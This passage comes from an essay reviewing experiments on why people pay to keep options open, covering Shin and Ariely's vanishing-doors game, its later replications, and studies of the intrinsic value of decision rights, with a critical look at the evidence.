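Experiment 2 therefore varied how much people knew. The 105 players each had 50 clicks, and every room now paid an average of 6 cents. Some players began with no information. Others first played 50 unpaid practice clicks with the same rooms. A third group read in the instructions that the averages were identical and saw a graph of the three payoff distributions, but didn't learn which distribution belonged to which room.

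People who had practiced or read the description switched less overall, but the threat of vanishing doors still made them switch more. This increase did not differ significantly depending on what players knew.

Switching more is not necessarily wasteful. Shin and Ariely give the example of a player who needs 15 clicks in each room to learn what it pays. With permanent doors, she could do this in three long visits and switch only twice. With vanishing doors, she would have to go back and forth, switching at least six times. Shin and Ariely therefore calculated three more measures to separate such learning from waste.

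| Measure, averaged per player | Doors could vanish | Doors were permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in which the player entered a room, clicked once and went back | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Point in the game at which the player stopped visiting the first room she dropped | click 27.14 | click 9.8 |
| Clicks invested before settling in one room | 10.07 | 4.49 |

The one-click visits are the hardest to justify as learning, because each reveals a single payoff and uses two clicks that earn nothing, one to enter the room and one to go back. But players made only 0.36 of these visits on average when doors could disappear, so they explain little of the extra switching.

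The point at which players dropped a room is weaker evidence of waste. A player with permanent doors who leaves a room at click 10 can still return at click 40 if the other rooms disappoint her, while a player with vanishing doors has to keep visiting the room to keep that option. Dropping a room later therefore shows that she used clicks to keep it available, but not that she used too many.

Shin and Ariely use the number of clicks that players with permanent doors made before settling on a room as a standard for how much information people need. By that standard, players whose doors could disappear used more than twice as many clicks as necessary. But players with permanent doors may have settled early because they could change their minds later. Also, the two kinds of count in the table cannot both include every click from the start of the game, because nobody can settle in one room before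 dropping another.

Even after practice, a player could reasonably have believed that one room was better. If she divided her 50 practice clicks evenly, the averages she saw in the two most variable rooms would typically have differed by about a cent through luck alone. The written description provides a cleaner test, because players who received it were told that all the rooms paid the same on average. Even then, someone who liked steady payments, or the chance of a large one, could search for the room that suited her. With only 17 or 18 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could also easily have missed a sizable reduction in the effect.

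Two further results led Shin and Ariely to favor loss aversion as the explanation. First, practice widened the gap between the groups in how soon they first dropped a room. Shin and Ariely attribute this to players having felt the loss of doors during practice, but practice may also have taught players with permanent doors that there was little to search for. Second, the first room players dropped was four times as likely to be the one they knew less about. Shin and Ariely argue that someone interested in information would drop the room she already knew well, while someone who had become attached to a room by using it would keep it. But people also click more in rooms where they have earned more. A player who leaves a room after one poor payoff and never returns will know little about it, whether or not she is attached to the others.

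### Charging for each switch

People often focus less on money they fail to earn than on money they hand over, so Experiment 3 tested whether players switched so often because a lost click did not feel like a cost. The 86 players had 100 practice clicks followed by 100 paid ones. Some of them also paid a 3-cent fee for every switch, and the screen showed the fee each time.

Across players with and without the fee, those whose doors could vanish switched an average of 13.26 times, compared with 5.36 times for those with permanent doors. Shin and Ariely found no significant evidence that the fee reduced this difference. They concluded that people want to keep options open even when the cost is explicit and twice as large.

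The claim that the fee doubled the cost of a switch is doubtful. The paper values a click in a room at 3 cents, so a 3-cent fee would double the cost. But its list of payoffs gives an average of 10 cents a click for this experiment. If the list is right, the fee raised the cost only from 10 cents to 13.

The players also seem to have responded to the fee. They switched 6.65 times with it and 10.8 times without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066). Shin and Ariely describe this effect as much smaller than that of the threat, but the numbers they compare, 3.48 and 13.41, are test statistics, not numbers of switches. The fee reduced switching by about 4 switches, and the threat increased it by about 8. The fee probably had a real effect, because Ashby and Teodorescu (2019), in *The effect of switching costs on choice-inertia and its consequences*, found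 that charging people money to switch made them more likely to stay with the same option, even an inferior one. The door players were probably willing to pay to save a door, but only up to a limit.

### Doors that can come back

Either a liking for choice or a dislike of loss would produce the results so far. To tell them apart, Experiment 4 let some players bring back a door after it had vanished. A small box appeared where the door had been, and clicking on it restored the door and took the player into the room. Depending on the group, this cost nothing, 6 cents or 30 cents.

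When restoration is free, entering a room takes one click whether its door has vanished or is permanent, so saving the door has no option value. The 91 players had 100 clicks each and switched as follows.

| What happened to neglected doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| They stayed | 6.06 |
| They vanished for good | 12.76 |
| They vanished, but restoring one was free | 10.38 |
| They vanished, and restoring one cost 6 cents | 13.00 |
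| They vanished, and restoring one cost 30 cents | 12.12 |

If people switched doors to protect their flexibility, only the group whose doors vanished for good should have switched more, apart from some extra switching where restoring a door was expensive. If they switched because they disliked seeing options disappear, all the groups with vanishing doors should have switched about equally, and more than the group with permanent doors. The results fit the second explanation much better. Players who could restore doors for free switched significantly more than players with permanent doors (p = 0.016), and not significantly less than players who lost doors for good. Shin and Ariely concluded that people pay to keep options more to avoid the pain of losing them than for the pleasure of having them. They call this initial evidence and limit the conclusion to their own setup.

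Experiment 4 also made the rooms unequal, with average payoffs of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents. Shin and Ariely wanted to know whether players had been keeping every door because equal rooms gave them no reason to drop one, much as Shafir and colleagues' subjects put off choosing between closely matched options. The threat of losing doors still roughly doubled switching. In a further experiment with 35 people and the same three average payoffs, players under threat switched 10.13 times on average and the others 4.26 times.

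However, the unequal rooms also gave players a better reason to explore. Payments varied so much that after ten clicks in each of the two best rooms, the better one would look worse about one time in six. *Foraging for Alternatives* (Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer, 2014) describes the task as extremely demanding even when every door is permanent. Some of the switching in Experiment 4 was surely worthwhile, but this does not explain why players who could restore doors for free switched more than players whose doors were permanent.

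### How well Experiment 4 supports aversion to loss

The most important comparison is between players who could restore doors for free and players whose doors never disappeared, but the reported statistics imply groups of only about 16 to 26 people. Players with free restoration made 4.3 more switches, though with groups this small the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 8. Players whose doors disappeared for good made 6.7 more switches than players whose doors never disappeared. Free restoration could therefore have removed most of the threat's effect or none of it. The best single estimate is that it removed about a third, so a wish for flexibility may play a part alongside an aversion to loss.

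The comparison among the three restoration prices is inconclusive. Shin and Ariely take the lack of a significant difference as further evidence that players were not weighing costs and benefits. At 30 cents, restoring a door cost as much as ten clicks would earn, so a player who wanted flexibility should have guarded her doors almost as carefully as if they vanished forever. When restoration was free, she should have ignored them. Switching was lowest when restoration was free, but the difference could have been due to chance. A mixture of the two motives could produce this pattern, and failing to find a difference between such small groups is not good evidence that there was none. Many players may also never have intended to restore a door at any price, in which case the price would not have affected them.

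Some players may not have understood or fully believed that they could restore a door for free. The New York Times wrote that they knew this. The paper also states that players knew the price, but it doesn't report a test of their understanding or how often they restored a door. A player who kept all her doors open would never have seen the box that restored one. The extra 4.3 switches cost her only about 13 cents, a small price if she doubted the box.

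The number of switches is also an imperfect measure of how much people spend on saving doors. A player may enter a room because its door is about to vanish, because she wants to learn what it pays, or because she had forgotten the room until its door began to shrink. Shin and Ariely partly addressed the last possibility in a separate experiment, where making the disappearance more or less conspicuous had no observable effect on what players did. But the instructions also explained how to rescue a door, which some players may have taken as a hint that they should. Recording how far each door had shrunk when a player clicked on it, and how long she then stayed in the room, would help distinguish rescues from exploration.

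Even if Experiment 4 does show aversion to option loss, the aversion could be a learned proxy. Opportunities outside the laboratory seldom come back for free, so a habit of saving them will usually have benefited people. If the aversion was learned this way, it should fade as players gain experience of a game in which saving doors is pointless. To test this, an experimenter would have to make sure that players let doors vanish and then restored them, and follow those players through many games. In Experiment 3, the effect of the threat lasted through all 100 paid clicks, which came after 100 practice clicks, but those players could not restore a door and so could not learn that losing one was harmless.

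Some of Ariely's other work has also come into question. *Psychological Science* retracted Ariely and Wertenbroch's 2002 paper on self-imposed deadlines on September 2, 2026, so its experiments no longer count as evidence that people will commit themselves. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), the research blog Data Colada had found signs of tampering in the data, and a new replication had failed to support the original findings. Wertenbroch asked for the retraction. Ariely said the data could not be trusted and that he was not sure how this had happened. Another journal had already retracted a 2012 paper on dishonesty that he coauthored. In *About the investigation of my work* (2024), a statement that Duke University approved, Ariely wrote that the university's investigation had found no evidence that he falsified data or knowingly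 used falsified data.

Retraction Watch does not list the door experiments among the papers in question, and the experiments' main result does not depend on Shin and Ariely's data alone. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, and Neth and colleagues ran their own versions of the game and also found that people switched more when doors could vanish. Neither version let players bring a door back, so these replications do not show whether people were trying to keep their options open or avoid a loss.

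## Later tests of whether keeping doors open is a mistake, 2009 onward

Players in the 2004 door experiments switched rooms about twice as often when doors could vanish, but the number of switches does not show how many were wasteful. Whether a switch is wasteful depends on what the player gives up to save the door and how much the room behind it might still pay.

### When saving a door pays

Suppose a player prefers a room that pays 3 cents a click but wants to keep the other two doors from vanishing. She can click on one of those doors, then the other, and then return to her room until the first door is about to vanish again. This uses three of every fifteen clicks on doors, so she gives up a fifth of her income. If she divided her time equally among the three rooms, she would use fewer clicks on doors but spend two-thirds of her time outside the room she prefers.

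Saving a single door costs two door-clicks, or 6 cents. It pays only if

chance that the room is better × gain per click × clicks left > 6 cents

When Shin and Ariely made the rooms unequal, the averages were 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents a click, so a player in the middle room could gain 0.5 cents a click by moving to the best one. Going to a neglected room and back to save its door costs her 6 cents. With 50 clicks left, a better room would bring her an extra 25 cents, so the trip is worthwhile only if the chance that the neglected room is better exceeds 6/25, or 0.24. With 20 clicks left, that chance must exceed 0.6. With 12 clicks left, she could gain at most 6 cents, so the trip cannot pay. If she knows that the rooms are equal, she has nothing to gain by moving, and saving a door never pays.

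These thresholds are probably too low, because they assume that she will learn at no cost which room is better and will have to save the door only once, though it starts shrinking again as soon as she leaves. But the players did not know the averages. With 50 clicks left, someone who believed that another room might pay 2 cents more would need only a 0.06 chance of that to justify saving the door.

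### Nine doors instead of three

Ejova and colleagues gave 32 people 300 clicks each and nine doors. For half of the participants, a door vanished if they neglected it for 15 clicks, as in the original game. Keeping all nine doors open would take nine of every 15 clicks and leave only six that earned anything, and the researchers expected people to let at least a few doors vanish.

Half of the players had rooms that all gave an average of 3 points a click. The others had three rooms that gave 1 point, three that gave 3 and three that gave 5. None of the players knew which arrangement they had. Among players whose doors could vanish, those with equal rooms typically still had 4 to 6 doors at the end, while those with unequal rooms had 1 to 3. According to one sentence in the paper, players with unequal rooms switched more, but the paper's other results contradict this.

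Players with unequal rooms had more reason to keep doors open early on. Someone in a 3-point room with 250 clicks left would gain 500 points by moving to a 5-point room, so giving up 6 points to save a door is worthwhile if the chance that it leads to such a room is just over 1%. These players ended up with fewer doors because they found rooms worth staying in and mostly dropped the bad ones. Players with equal rooms could not know that no room was better than the others, so much of their searching was reasonable too. Ejova and colleagues conclude that people have trouble letting options go mainly when the options are hard to tell apart.

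Switching is harder to defend in the last ten clicks, when players had almost no time left to use any door they saved. Players with equal rooms and vanishing doors still switched about four times in those clicks, giving up about 12 of the 30 points available. But each group had only eight people, so one or two unusual players could have changed the average a lot. Two of the eight players with equal rooms and permanent doors kept exploring for all 300 clicks, even though they had no door to save.

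### Rooms that may get worse

A player's reason for saving doors also depends on whether she expects her present room to stay good. Neth and colleagues varied this expectation in an experiment with 63 students, who visited three imaginary casinos and had 100 clicks in each. Each casino had three rooms, with one slot machine per room. For some students, neglected rooms closed as in the door game. The students read in the instructions that, according to rumor, the machines in one casino paid a little more the longer a visitor kept playing, those in another paid less and less, and those in the third stayed the same. In every casino, a machine supposedly returned to its starting level when the player left the room.

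The rumors were false and the machines followed the same rules in all three casinos, so any difference in behavior had to come from what the students expected. In the casino with supposedly stable machines, students switched rooms 5.5 times on average when rooms stayed open and 8.9 times when they could close. The threat of closure had a larger effect where machines were said to run down. Students who believed that rumor had a good reason to keep a second room available, because they could alternate between the two and always play a fresh machine. Where machines were said to improve with use, students would expect to start again from the bottom if they left. They switched least there, but the threat of closure still made them switch more.

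The students therefore adjusted in the right direction, but that doesn't show they switched the right amount. The rooms gave averages of 50, 55 and 60 points, so entering and leaving a room meant giving up about 110 points. A student in the middle room could gain only 5 points a click by finding the best one. With 50 clicks left, looking for it was worthwhile only if the chance of finding it exceeded 0.44. In the stable casino, students lost about 190 points through the 3.4 extra switches, or 3% to 4% of their earnings. The students under threat did not detectably get better at finding the best room. Some of the extra switches may have been necessary to keep exploring at all.

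### Comparing people with a model player

When options can vanish, two people who follow the same strategy may behave very differently if one happens to lose a good option early. Navarro, Tran and Baz (2018) dealt with this in *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task* by having a computer model play the same games. They recruited 400 people online for one experiment and 300 for another. Each person played three games of 50 clicks with six options, labeled A to F. Two options initially paid an average of 20 points, one paid 40, one paid 60 and two paid 80, and individual payoffs varied around these averages with a standard deviation of 6. Depending on the group, the averages stayed fixed, drifted slowly or drifted fast.

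For half of the groups, a counter beside each option showed how many clicks remained before the option vanished. The counter started at 15, fell by one with every click on another option and returned to 15 when the player chose that option. It turned orange at 6 and red at 3. Each click on an option earned points at once, so switching had no separate penalty. To save an option, a player gave up only the difference between its payoff and the best option's, about 20 points for the 60-point option and 60 for a 20-point option.

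The model learns by means of a Kalman filter, a statistical method for tracking a quantity that may drift, using noisy measurements. For each option, it stores an estimate of the average payoff and a measure, S, of how uncertain that estimate is. After each click on an option, it corrects the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (payoff − old estimate)

K = (S + drift) / (S + drift + noise)

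Here "drift" is the variance of the change in an option's average from one click to the next, and "noise" is the variance of individual payoffs, which is 36. The model starts with an estimate of 50 and an S of 1,000. If nothing drifts and the first click pays 80, K is 0.97, so the estimate jumps to 79 and S falls to about 35. After a second click, the estimate moves only about halfway to the new payoff. S then stays the same until the next click on that option. With fast drift, S grows by 144 for every click spent elsewhere, so after ten of them the estimate is more uncertain than it was at the start.

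The model chooses using a rule called Thompson sampling. For each option, it draws a random number from a bell curve centered on the estimate for that option, with a width that reflects the uncertainty, and then picks the option with the highest number. It almost never picks an option that is clearly poor, but it sometimes returns to one that looks poor if the estimate is very uncertain. It picks each option about as often as that option is likely to be the best.

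This is a sensible way to play but not the best one, because the model ignores the counters and does not plan ahead. As a result, it performs worse when options can vanish, and it loses some good options that a perfect player would save. Navarro and colleagues use the model for comparison because it predicted people's behavior well when options were permanent. They set its drift and noise to the true values without fitting anything to people's choices, and its rate of good choices still correlated with people's at between 0.93 and 0.96. In the games with counters, it therefore gives an estimate of what the same people would have done if they had ignored the threat.

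People responded to the risk that options would vanish. By the end of a game, they typically had 3 to 4 options left, while the model had 1 to 2. They also switched more often than the model in almost every comparison, whereas with permanent options they had switched about as often or slightly less. The table gives the percentage of good choices in the last five clicks. A good choice is one of the two options with the highest average at that moment, even if one of those has already vanished.

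| Drift in payoffs | Experiment 1, permanent options | Experiment 1, vanishing options | Experiment 2, permanent options | Experiment 2, vanishing options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 82% | 93% | 82% |
| Slow | 68% | 54% | 75% | 60% |
| Fast | 50% | 41% | 70% | 53% |

Part of each drop is unavoidable, because nobody can choose an option that has vanished. But people also made fewer good choices than the model did under the same threat, especially in their first game. The results without drift are the strongest evidence of a mistake. One click on each is enough to tell a 20-point option from an 80-point one, and without drift a poor option never improves, so saving one in the last five clicks could not be useful. However, participants received $1.70 whatever they scored, so these mistakes lost them only points.

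### A game with a known best strategy

To measure overpayment exactly, researchers need a game simple enough that they can calculate the best strategy. Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues, in *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, designed such a game and had 3,632 people play it. Each participant had 100 presses and one button, which gave a point, worth a cent, with some unknown probability. Participants could switch to a new button at any time for free but could never return to the old one.

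The best strategy is to keep a button that has never failed and leave one as soon as its failures equal its successes. The instructions said all probabilities were equally likely, so a button with one success and one failure should succeed half the time, the same as an untried one. The untried button is the better choice because it might turn out to be excellent, and she can drop it if it isn't. When successes outnumber failures, the decision depends on how many presses remain. After three successes and one failure, for example, she should move on only if she has at least 39 presses left.

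People followed much of this strategy. About 97% of the time, they stayed with a button that had not yet failed, and most tried fairly few buttons. But they held on to poor buttons for too long. When a button's failures exceeded its successes by two, they kept it close to half the time. A button with one success and three failures can be expected to succeed a third of the time, compared with half for a new one. People had abandoned nearly all such buttons before the gap reached five. Sukhov and colleagues excluded anyone who kept a button until its failures exceeded its successes by 20, so the results slightly understate how long people persisted.

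When a button was neither very good nor very bad, participants also became a little more likely to leave it as their presses ran out. They should have become less likely to leave, because finding a better button is less useful when few presses remain.

Reluctance to lose an option makes people switch too much in the door game and would make them stay too long in this one, so it could explain both results. But people might also stay with a poor button out of habit, because they are too optimistic about it, or because they have already invested presses in it. Sukhov and colleagues did not run a version in which abandoned buttons remained available, so their experiment cannot show whether it mattered to people that the loss was permanent.

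### Hedge or bias

Neth and colleagues argue that keeping options open is sensible because, outside the laboratory, people can rarely be sure that a good option will stay good, and a spare protects them if it doesn't. If this were the main reason people save options, they should keep many more when payoffs drift than when payoffs are fixed. In the first experiment by Navarro and colleagues, people had an average of 5.2 options available over the course of a game with fast drift and 4.6 in a game with none. In the second, where one option often became far better than the rest, drift made no consistent difference. Most of the saving therefore had little to do with how much the payoffs actually changed.

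People may have believed that payoffs were changing when they weren't. *Devaluation of Unchosen Options* (2020) reanalyzed choices from a two-option game and found that a model that wrongly assumes change explained them better than one that gives more weight to rewards than to failures. Guo's *Why so gloomy?* (2018) also considers players who make this mistake. But when options were permanent, Navarro's participants switched no more than a model with the correct drift, so they did not seem to overestimate change in general. For this explanation to work, the threat of losing an option would have had to make payoffs seem less stable. Believing that payoffs change also doesn't necessarily send people back to neglected options. In the 2020 reanalysis, people valued the unchosen option less and less, which helps explain why they kept choosing the same one.

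Navarro and colleagues suggest that people may instead be hedging against their own limitations. A player who looks only a few clicks ahead without realizing it should let options go easily, because a poor option is unlikely to become useful that soon. But a player who knows she plans badly might keep options she can't yet see a use for. Guo's simulations show that one bias can sometimes compensate for another. Simulated players who wrongly assumed that the options were changing and used a simple rule for choosing earned more in the long run if they also expected too little from options at the start. Simulating short-sighted players could show whether keeping spare options similarly compensates for their short-sightedness.

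This explanation is hard to test because it fits almost any number of spare options. It does suggest that people should keep fewer options as they get to know a game, and they did. In the first experiment, people let more options go as their scores rose from 65.5 points a click in the first game to 70.5 in the third. But even in the third game they kept more options than the model did, and the decline could also have come from a dislike of losing options that faded with practice.

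Loss aversion can explain why people behaved differently only when options could vanish. Like Shin and Ariely, Navarro and colleagues compare losing an option to losing a possession, since players start with six options that the game then threatens to take away. In *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains*, Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016) found that most people explore more when they might lose something than when they might gain, even if exploring is costly. This supports the idea that threats change how people search, but it also means that players who switch more under threat may be looking harder for information, without being attached to the options themselves.

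Navarro's game did not let players bring back a lost option either, so the fourth door experiment still seems to be the only direct test of loss aversion against a wish for flexibility. There has been little follow-up work since 2018. In 2020, 160 people played a version of Navarro's game and filled in personality questionnaires for the University of Melbourne project *Examining the Effect of Option Loss on Decision Making in Anxiety and Depression*. The researchers expected anxious people to have more trouble settling on a good option, but according to the project's page, the results have not yet been analyzed.

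The timing of people's choices suggests another explanation. A player who wants to save an option with as few clicks as possible should wait until its counter reaches 1, and so return to it every 15 clicks. Returning when the counter reaches 8 takes nearly twice as many clicks. Navarro and colleagues compared how often people and the model chose options at each counter value. People's tendency to choose an option more often than the model did grew steadily as the counter fell from 15, with no sudden jump at 3, when the counter turned red, or at 1. The one exception was a peak at 10, which arose because many people began by clicking through all six options in order, so each option's counter stood at 10 when its turn came round again.

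An option with 11 clicks left is in no more danger than one with 15, since a player could click on each of the other five twice and still get back in time. But people treated the lower number as more urgent. Navarro and colleagues suggest that they may be overgeneralizing from dangers that increase with proximity, such as a predator, to one that, like the edge of a cliff, is harmless until the last step. However, the pattern comes from an exploratory analysis of averages. If some people always save an option at 10 clicks, others at 5 and others at 1, the average can rise gradually even though no individual's sense of urgency does.

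A habit of saving options can be a good hedge in everyday life and still be a mistake in a particular game. A player who has seen an option yield about 20 points every time, and who has five clicks left, gains nothing by saving it. Early in a game with unfamiliar payoffs, the same habit may lose her few points and occasionally save a valuable option.

Some evidence suggests that work experience affects how much people value keeping options open. Bonney, Plouffe and Brady (2016), in *Investigations of sales representatives' valuation of options*, ran three studies modeled on the door game and found that salespeople were more inclined than other people to value options that were about to disappear. The tendency was especially strong among rule-bound thinkers and people on incentive pay. Neglected customers may well buy from someone else, so the job could teach salespeople never to let an option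 lapse. Alternatively, people who hate losing options may be drawn to sales. Testing the same people before they start the job and again a year later would help distinguish these explanations.

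## What people give up to make their own decisions, 2011 onward

The players in the door games paid to keep rooms they already had. People also seek out choices they don't yet have, even ones that add nothing useful. Bown, Read and Summers (2002), in *The lure of choice*, asked people to choose between a single item and a pair. Those who chose the pair then picked one of the two items. Any given item was more popular as half of a pair than on its own.

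Bown (2006), in a thesis also called *The lure of choice*, describes several experiments of this kind. In one, 150 shoppers imagined taking a taxi to one side of a town or the other for a night out. Club Cherish charged £4 and played mediocre music, Club Diesel charged £12 and played good music, and Club Atom charged £15 for music no better than Diesel's. Diesel attracted 60% of people when Atom was on the same side of town, but only 36% when it was alone on its side. Cherish attracted 45% with Atom on its side and 36% without. Nobody picked Atom in a pilot test where people chose directly among the three clubs, but 19% of shoppers ended up there when it was on the same side as Cherish. Because they had gone to the side without Diesel, they would have paid £3 more than necessary for the same quality of music.

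Two clubs close together may be worth more than one, because the first might be closed. Bown removed this advantage in an experiment where students had one imaginary casino token for a single spin. Two of the three spinners were worth £22.50 on average and the third was worth less. One table had two spinners and the other had one. When the third spinner offered a smaller prize with a slightly better chance of winning, 52% to 54% of students chose the £22.50 spinner that shared a table with it, and 29% to 33% chose the one that was alone. The effect disappeared when the spinners stayed in the same places on the page but were no longer grouped into tables. When the third spinner was no better than the others in any respect, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

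In another experiment, people gave up more for a choice with an obvious answer. They could take £30 for certain or accept a 20% chance of reaching a second stage. For one group, the second stage was a 75% chance of £150, and 28% took the gamble. Another group could choose at the second stage between that lottery and a worse one, a 70% chance of £120, and 67% took the gamble. The gamble was worth £22.50 on average, so each extra gambler gave up £7.50 in expected winnings. But the money was imaginary, and some people may have reacted as if they could win both prizes.

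People's attraction to further choices can also improve their decisions. In a version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle based on a game show, students chose one of four boxes, and the experimenter then opened another that did not contain the prize. Each of the two remaining boxes had a 3/8 chance of containing it, compared with 1/4 for the student's own box. When students had to name the box they would switch to, 22% switched, compared with 34% when they could switch first and decide between the two boxes afterward. Bown and colleagues suggest that people favor further choices as a rule of thumb, which is very reliable in nature but less so in a world created by marketers. If people learned this rule from experience, a further choice would be a learned proxy for a better outcome.

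Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, found that participants liked signals that they would soon have a choice more than signals that they would not, although the monetary rewards were the same. Expecting a choice also increased activity in corticostriatal regions of the brain, which help process rewards. But participants did not have to give anything up to like a signal, and a signal that has usually come before something good can produce similar activity. The results are therefore compatible with people either valuing choice for itself or having learned to treat it as a proxy for good outcomes.

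### How to put a price on control

A person who refuses to let someone else decide may just expect the other person to do it badly. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method to separate this reason from a wish to be in control. In their game, a principal starts with the right to make a decision and may pass it to an agent. Whoever ends up with that right picks one of two projects and an effort level, which is just a number from 0 to 100 that the player pays for in points. In the example below, an effort of 60 gives the project a 60% chance of success and costs 36 points.

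Bartling and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. The agent privately states which project he would pick and how much effort he would put in.
2. Without seeing his answer, the principal states the lowest effort at which she would let him decide. She also states which project and effort she would choose herself.
3. If the agent's effort is at least as high as her minimum, he decides. Otherwise she does.
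4. The experimenters turn her answers into two lotteries. The control lottery has the payoffs and chances she would face if she kept the decision. The delegation lottery has those she would face if the agent put in exactly her minimum effort and picked the project he prefers.
5. In a later part of the session, she sees both lotteries, mixed in with those from nine other games and without any mention of principals or agents. For each, she states the smallest certain payment she would accept instead of playing it.

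The principal does best to set her minimum at the effort that makes keeping the decision and delegating it equally good. If she sets it lower, she may hand over the decision on terms she dislikes. If she sets it higher, she may keep the decision when she would have preferred to delegate. At her minimum, therefore,

value of the control lottery + value of being in control = value of the delegation lottery

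The second part of the session measures how much the participant values each of the two lotteries, and the difference is the value she places on being in control.

In one of the ten games, a successful project pays 220 points to the player who prefers it and 190 to the other, while a failed project pays each of them 100. A principal who cared only about her average earnings would choose an effort of 60 and expect 136 points after subtracting its cost. She would expect the same from delegating to an agent who put in an effort of 40, because he would bear the cost. The minimum effort she requires before delegating should therefore be 40. If she demands 65 instead, the delegation lottery has an expected value of 158.5 points, 16.5% more than she expects to earn by deciding for herself.

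On average, principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries. That difference is the most they would have given up for control, and their actual loss depended on the agent's offer. For example, a principal who demands 65 loses nothing by keeping the decision if the agent offers 30, but if he offers 50, she turns down a lottery worth 145 points to keep one worth 136.

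The method also accounts for several other reasons a principal might refuse to delegate. Her best minimum does not depend on how hard she expects the agent to work. If she dislikes risk or cares about the agent's earnings, that affects her minimum in the first part and the value she gives each lottery in the second part in the same way. She also has no reason to think she is more skillful than the agent, because skill plays no role.

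The experimenters varied the payoffs to find out what affects the value of control. Payoffs were twice as high in five of the games as in the other five, and the value of control rose in step with them, so it was not a small fixed sum that would matter less at higher stakes. The games also differed in how much the principal and agent disagreed about the projects. Principals valued control more when their interests were closer to the agent's, even though they had less reason to keep the decision then. Bartling and colleagues had expected conflict to be a possible source of the value of control.

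### Replication and a possible rule of thumb

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023), in *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, repeated the experiment in Cologne with the original instructions, a closer replication than most findings about paying for choice have had. Their 60 individual principals had an average premium of 17.0%, and the results did not differ significantly from the original ones.

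Buffat and colleagues also had 30 pairs of students play as principals. The two members of each pair could chat and had to agree on every answer. The pairs' average premium was 17.6%, although the researchers had expected pairs to care less about control for its own sake, since earlier research had found that teams come closer than individuals to maximizing their earnings. The premium differed greatly between the 21 pairs in which both members were content with how they had reached decisions and the nine in which at least one member felt excluded or had given up.

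| Principal | Average premium |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 17.0% |
| All pairs | 17.6% |
| Pairs without conflict | 8.6% |
| Pairs with conflict | 38.7% |

If discussing the problem halves the premium, part of the 17% may come from mistakes that a partner would catch. But the researchers sorted the pairs by what they said after the experiment, and pairs that work well together may differ in other ways from pairs that don't. The figure for pairs with conflict comes from only nine pairs. Those pairs talked less before confirming an answer, so their high premium may reflect confusion as much as a desire for control.

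A principal might mistakenly demand as much effort from the agent as she would put in herself, which seems fair but overlooks that the agent pays for his own effort. Suppose she cares only about average earnings, picks the best effort for herself, and sets the same number as the agent's minimum. In the game described above, she would appear to have a premium of 13%. Her apparent premium would be 39% in the games where both players earn the same from either project, and zero in four games with sharper conflict. Her average over all ten games would be about 15%, close to the observed figure, and she would seem to value control most when the players' interests coincided.

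This rule cannot explain everything, because the individual principals in Cologne had premiums significantly above zero in all ten games, including those four. The second part of the session doesn't correct for the rule, since it only measures what the two lotteries are worth. Comparing each principal's minimum with her own effort would show how many principals follow the rule.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp used matched lotteries and found a much smaller average premium, 5.0%, which also suggests that the size of the premium depends on the method. Their participants stated directly what they would pay for control, rather than expressing it as a minimum effort as in the original experiment. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, and a principal in the original experiment had more to decide.

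### Betting on oneself

Outside such games, people often keep a decision because they think they are better at it. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) measured this belief separately. Participants could bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and they also estimated each person's chance of answering correctly. To maximize their expected earnings given these estimates, they should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

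Suppose a participant thinks she has a 60% chance of answering correctly and her partner has a 70% chance. If she bets on herself, she gives up about 14% of what she could expect to earn by betting on her partner. If she instead thought her own chance was 75%, she would have a good reason to bet on herself. If her true chance was still only 60%, she would lose money by overestimating her ability, but she would not be paying for control. Economists who infer people's confidence from their bets may therefore overstate it, because some people may bet on themselves out of a wish to depend on themselves.

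Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) found a similar reluctance to delegate in *The intrinsic value of choice*. Participants could make a series of decisions themselves or hand them over, and they kept more decisions than would have maximized their earnings. This happened whether they stood to gain or lose money. The researchers measured how good participants thought they were at the task, and overconfidence did not explain the result. Participants also seemed to know that they were giving up money, so the result is hard to attribute to miscalculation, though they may have been following a habit despite knowing that it lost them money.

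These experiments rely on stated beliefs, which are a weaker safeguard than a game that involves no skill, because someone may privately feel surer of her answer than she admits. Such modesty could distort the results of the quiz bets but not those of the delegation game, so it is useful that the two agree.

### Wanting options and wanting to decide

A person may keep a decision because she wants several options, wants to be the one who decides, or believes that she will choose better than anyone else. Experiments often combine these reasons. A principal who delegates gives up both her authority and her choice of projects, so either loss could explain the 16.7%. In Bown's experiments, the participants always decided for themselves, and only the number of items differed. The quiz bettors did not get more options by betting on themselves, so a liking for options cannot explain their choices.

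In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) ran several versions of a delegation experiment in France and Japan to find out whether people want to decide for the sake of independence from others, power, or self-reliance. People in both countries valued control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. This fits the finding of Bartling and colleagues that principals did not value control more when they disagreed with the agent. If principals enjoyed imposing their will, we might expect them to value control more in those cases. People may want their results to depend on their own actions, even when nobody is trying to interfere.

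*On the economic value of decision rights* (Meemann) reports another two-stage experiment, in which the value people placed on deciding depended on the size of the stakes, the risk, and whether they faced gains or losses. People who cared more about self-determination placed a higher value on decisions that could not benefit them materially. This association suggests that the value of deciding depends on the person as well as the task, but it cannot show whether people learned to want control because it had usually benefited them.

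In Tarroux's experiments with Le Lec, adding a worse item made a menu less attractive. This is a reason not to equate valuing control with liking options, since the same person could prefer a short menu and still insist on choosing from it herself. An experimenter could test this directly by separately varying the length of the menu and who chooses from it, then measuring how much the same people would pay for their preferred length and for the right to choose.

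### People who would rather not decide

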